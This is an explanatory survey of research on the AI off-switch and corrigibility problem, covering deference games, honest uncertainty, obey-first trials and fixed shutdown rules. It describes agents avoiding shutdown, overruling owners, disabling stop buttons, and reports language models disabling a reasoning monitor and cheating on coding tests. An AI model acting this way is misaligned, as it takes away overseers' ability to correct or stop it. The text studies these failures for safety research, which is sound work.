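The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this robot because none of the possibilities the robot considers matches the person's reward. A robot that learns from corrections can end up in a similar position without a programming error. In the earlier example, ten pushes of the cup away from a vase gave odds of 45 to 1 that the person cared about the laptop. A robot equally confident about the +10 or −10 route would ignore anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time.

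### When the person and the robot see different things

The person may also lack facts that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot can then do better by not always waiting for the person's decision, even if the person is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome.

In the main example, an AI assistant has code to delete files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

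| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person does best to allow it only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the person knows that any code they are asked about is modern. The average payoff then rises to 1.75, the highest the two can achieve.

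Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a second version of the game, the assistant should always wait if the person sees only whether the system is version 1 or 2. If the person can also tell version 1.0 from 1.1, the assistant should run one kind of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, because the person and the assistant can now block the one very harmful combination without blocking so many good ones. Letting the assistant send a limited message can also reduce deference. But if it can communicate everything it has observed, there is always a best policy in which it waits every time.

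In these examples, the robot raises the shared payoff by avoiding shutdown, so it isn't obvious that anyone should object. Garber and colleagues reply that this payoff may not capture everything the person wants, as is usual with a learned reward. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

### Keeping the robot honestly uncertain

One way to keep a robot accepting corrections is to stop it from becoming more confident than its evidence justifies. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people are only partly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. For robots that learn from pushes, a Kalman filter that allows preferences to drift already helps prevent overconfidence.

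Designers have to limit how much uncertainty they give the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

The person's decision must also be able to resolve the robot's uncertainty, or that uncertainty gives the robot no reason to wait. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that some human actions leave a robot unsure of the goal however reliable the person is. Suppose one goal has a single best action, and another has two equally good ones, including that same action. If a robot starts with even odds and sees a perfectly rational person take the shared action, it can raise its probability for the first goal only to two thirds. Waiting for the person's decision can't remove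 the remaining doubt, because the person may act the same way under both goals.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the person is the robot's only source of further information, and the researchers acknowledge that this matters. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of other sources as a separate condition for deference, alongside honest uncertainty and an informative person. A household robot could easily violate this condition by learning from how people carry their own cups.

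Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even a well-designed robot that is uncertain about what its owner wants may not defer. In one example, an assistant is 90% sure that its owner would like a hotel. Booking it could be worth anywhere from −10 to 90, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking an owner who never errs is worth 40.5. The advantage of asking disappears once the owner's answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time.

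At an error rate of 2%, the assistant would still be willing to listen to the answer, but it would book the hotel either way. A robot can therefore have an incentive to learn from people without having an incentive to obey them. Neth adds that some robots may not value learning either. Decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes can favour avoiding evidence that might mislead. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable, and a robot that expects to update imperfectly can have reason to refuse free information.

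It may be reasonable for a robot to overrule someone who is probably mistaken. Neth accepts this if the robot's prior is reasonable, but points out that a good prior over people's preferences is presumably as hard to specify as a good reward. This is a strong objection to relying on uncertainty alone, since the reason for making the robot uncertain was that a reward is hard to write.

### Obeying first and checking the model

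Milli and colleagues propose that the robot obey every order for an initial period and test its own model during that time. After each order, the robot estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to choose the ordered action. If the robot's features are adequate, the two actions should almost always match. If they differ too often, the robot continues to obey every order after the initial period.

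In the simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others. But the trial reveals a missing feature only if the robot receives orders that its model can't explain. If the model has no feature for a vase, the trial would reveal this on a desk without a laptop, but not if the vase stood beside the laptop throughout. The robot might then stop obeying just before somebody moved the vase.

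Carey gives a worse case, in which the robot's model treats two different actions as one. Suppose a robot can't tell carrying a cup level from carrying it tilted. The person always orders it to carry the cup level, and the robot records that it predicted "carry the cup" correctly every time. When the trial ends, it may tilt every cup. It passed the test because the same fault affected both its predictions and its record of what the person wanted.

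An early period of obedience is still useful because it has little downside and catches some errors. A robot could also repeat the test when its surroundings change, but it would have to start obeying again just when it had become confident.

### Making acceptance a fixed rule

The remaining option is to make the robot accept corrections regardless of what its learned goal implies. In Carey's game, a robot with a hard-coded shutdown command gives the person an expected value of 0.9, even though one robot in ten is faulty. But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the command works, it does, and the expected value becomes negative again.

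Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this. If the reward is large, a robot without any fault shuts down too and does nothing useful. If the reward only matches what the robot expected to earn by continuing, its behaviour depends on trivial details. The robot stays obedient if avoiding the switch has even a slight disadvantage, but avoids the switch if doing so has a slight benefit, such as letting it reuse the switch's parts. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems suggesting that the difficulty is general. Agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

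In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) proposes changing the goal itself. The robot first gets a free option to refuse any correction, so it has no reason to give anything up to avoid corrections another way. When it chooses an action, it receives a new reward equal to the value predicted under the original goal if it took that action and refused corrections. It also receives a small bonus for accepting corrections, and it ignores all later rewards.

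Suppose going straight to a target is worth 10, but only 5 if the robot lets people stop it. Disabling the stop button first takes extra time and lowers the value to 9. With a bonus of 0.1, the rewards are:

| Robot's choice | Original value | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept a stop | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the button, refuse to stop | 9 | 9 |
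| Disable the button, accept a stop | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now goes straight to its destination and stops if asked. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't itself reward the robot for keeping that goal, and that the robot performs no worse before someone requests a correction. The comparison assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the robot has.

The method still depends on tampering having a downside for the robot, as Hudson acknowledges. If taking the button apart brought a small benefit and raised the original value from 9 to 10.2, the robot would take it apart, as in Carey's example. The robot could also cause serious damage before anyone had time to correct it.

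In one simulated grid, agents trained this way usually didn't try to avoid shutdown, while agents trained in other ways almost never behaved as intended. Hudson also tested three language models by describing the new goal in their instructions. The models had to pass coding tests, which they could do only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected in their reasoning that they intended to cheat. With the ordinary goal, they disabled the monitor 73% of the time when told that they could. With the new goal, they did so 1% of the time, but they still tried to cheat in about 92% of cases. Making a system accept corrections doesn't improve the rest of its goal, so somebody still has to notice what is wrong and correct it.

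Other proposals rank accepting correction above the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) puts deference first, followed by keeping the off switch accessible, honesty, limited side effects and finally the task reward. Its guarantees depend on how accurately the system learns to estimate each of these. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) goes further and proposes training systems whose only goal is to accept correction.

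A fixed rule also has to specify whose corrections count. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between accepting correction from legitimate authorities and submitting to anyone, and describes combining the first with protection against misuse as unsolved. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) limits the requirement to specified circumstances, which designers would have to choose well.

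Robot arms have an easier version of this problem because they can separate yielding from learning. An arm can yield to a toddler's push without changing its weights, and it can yield to a push that its features don't explain while learning less from it. This resembles Carey's recommendation of a small, carefully verified module that can override the rest of the system. The separation protects the person only while the planner has no incentive to avoid being pushed. If designers add a model of when people intervene, so that the robot can ask better questions or approach a laptop cautiously, the planner could also use that model to carry the cup where nobody can reach the arm.
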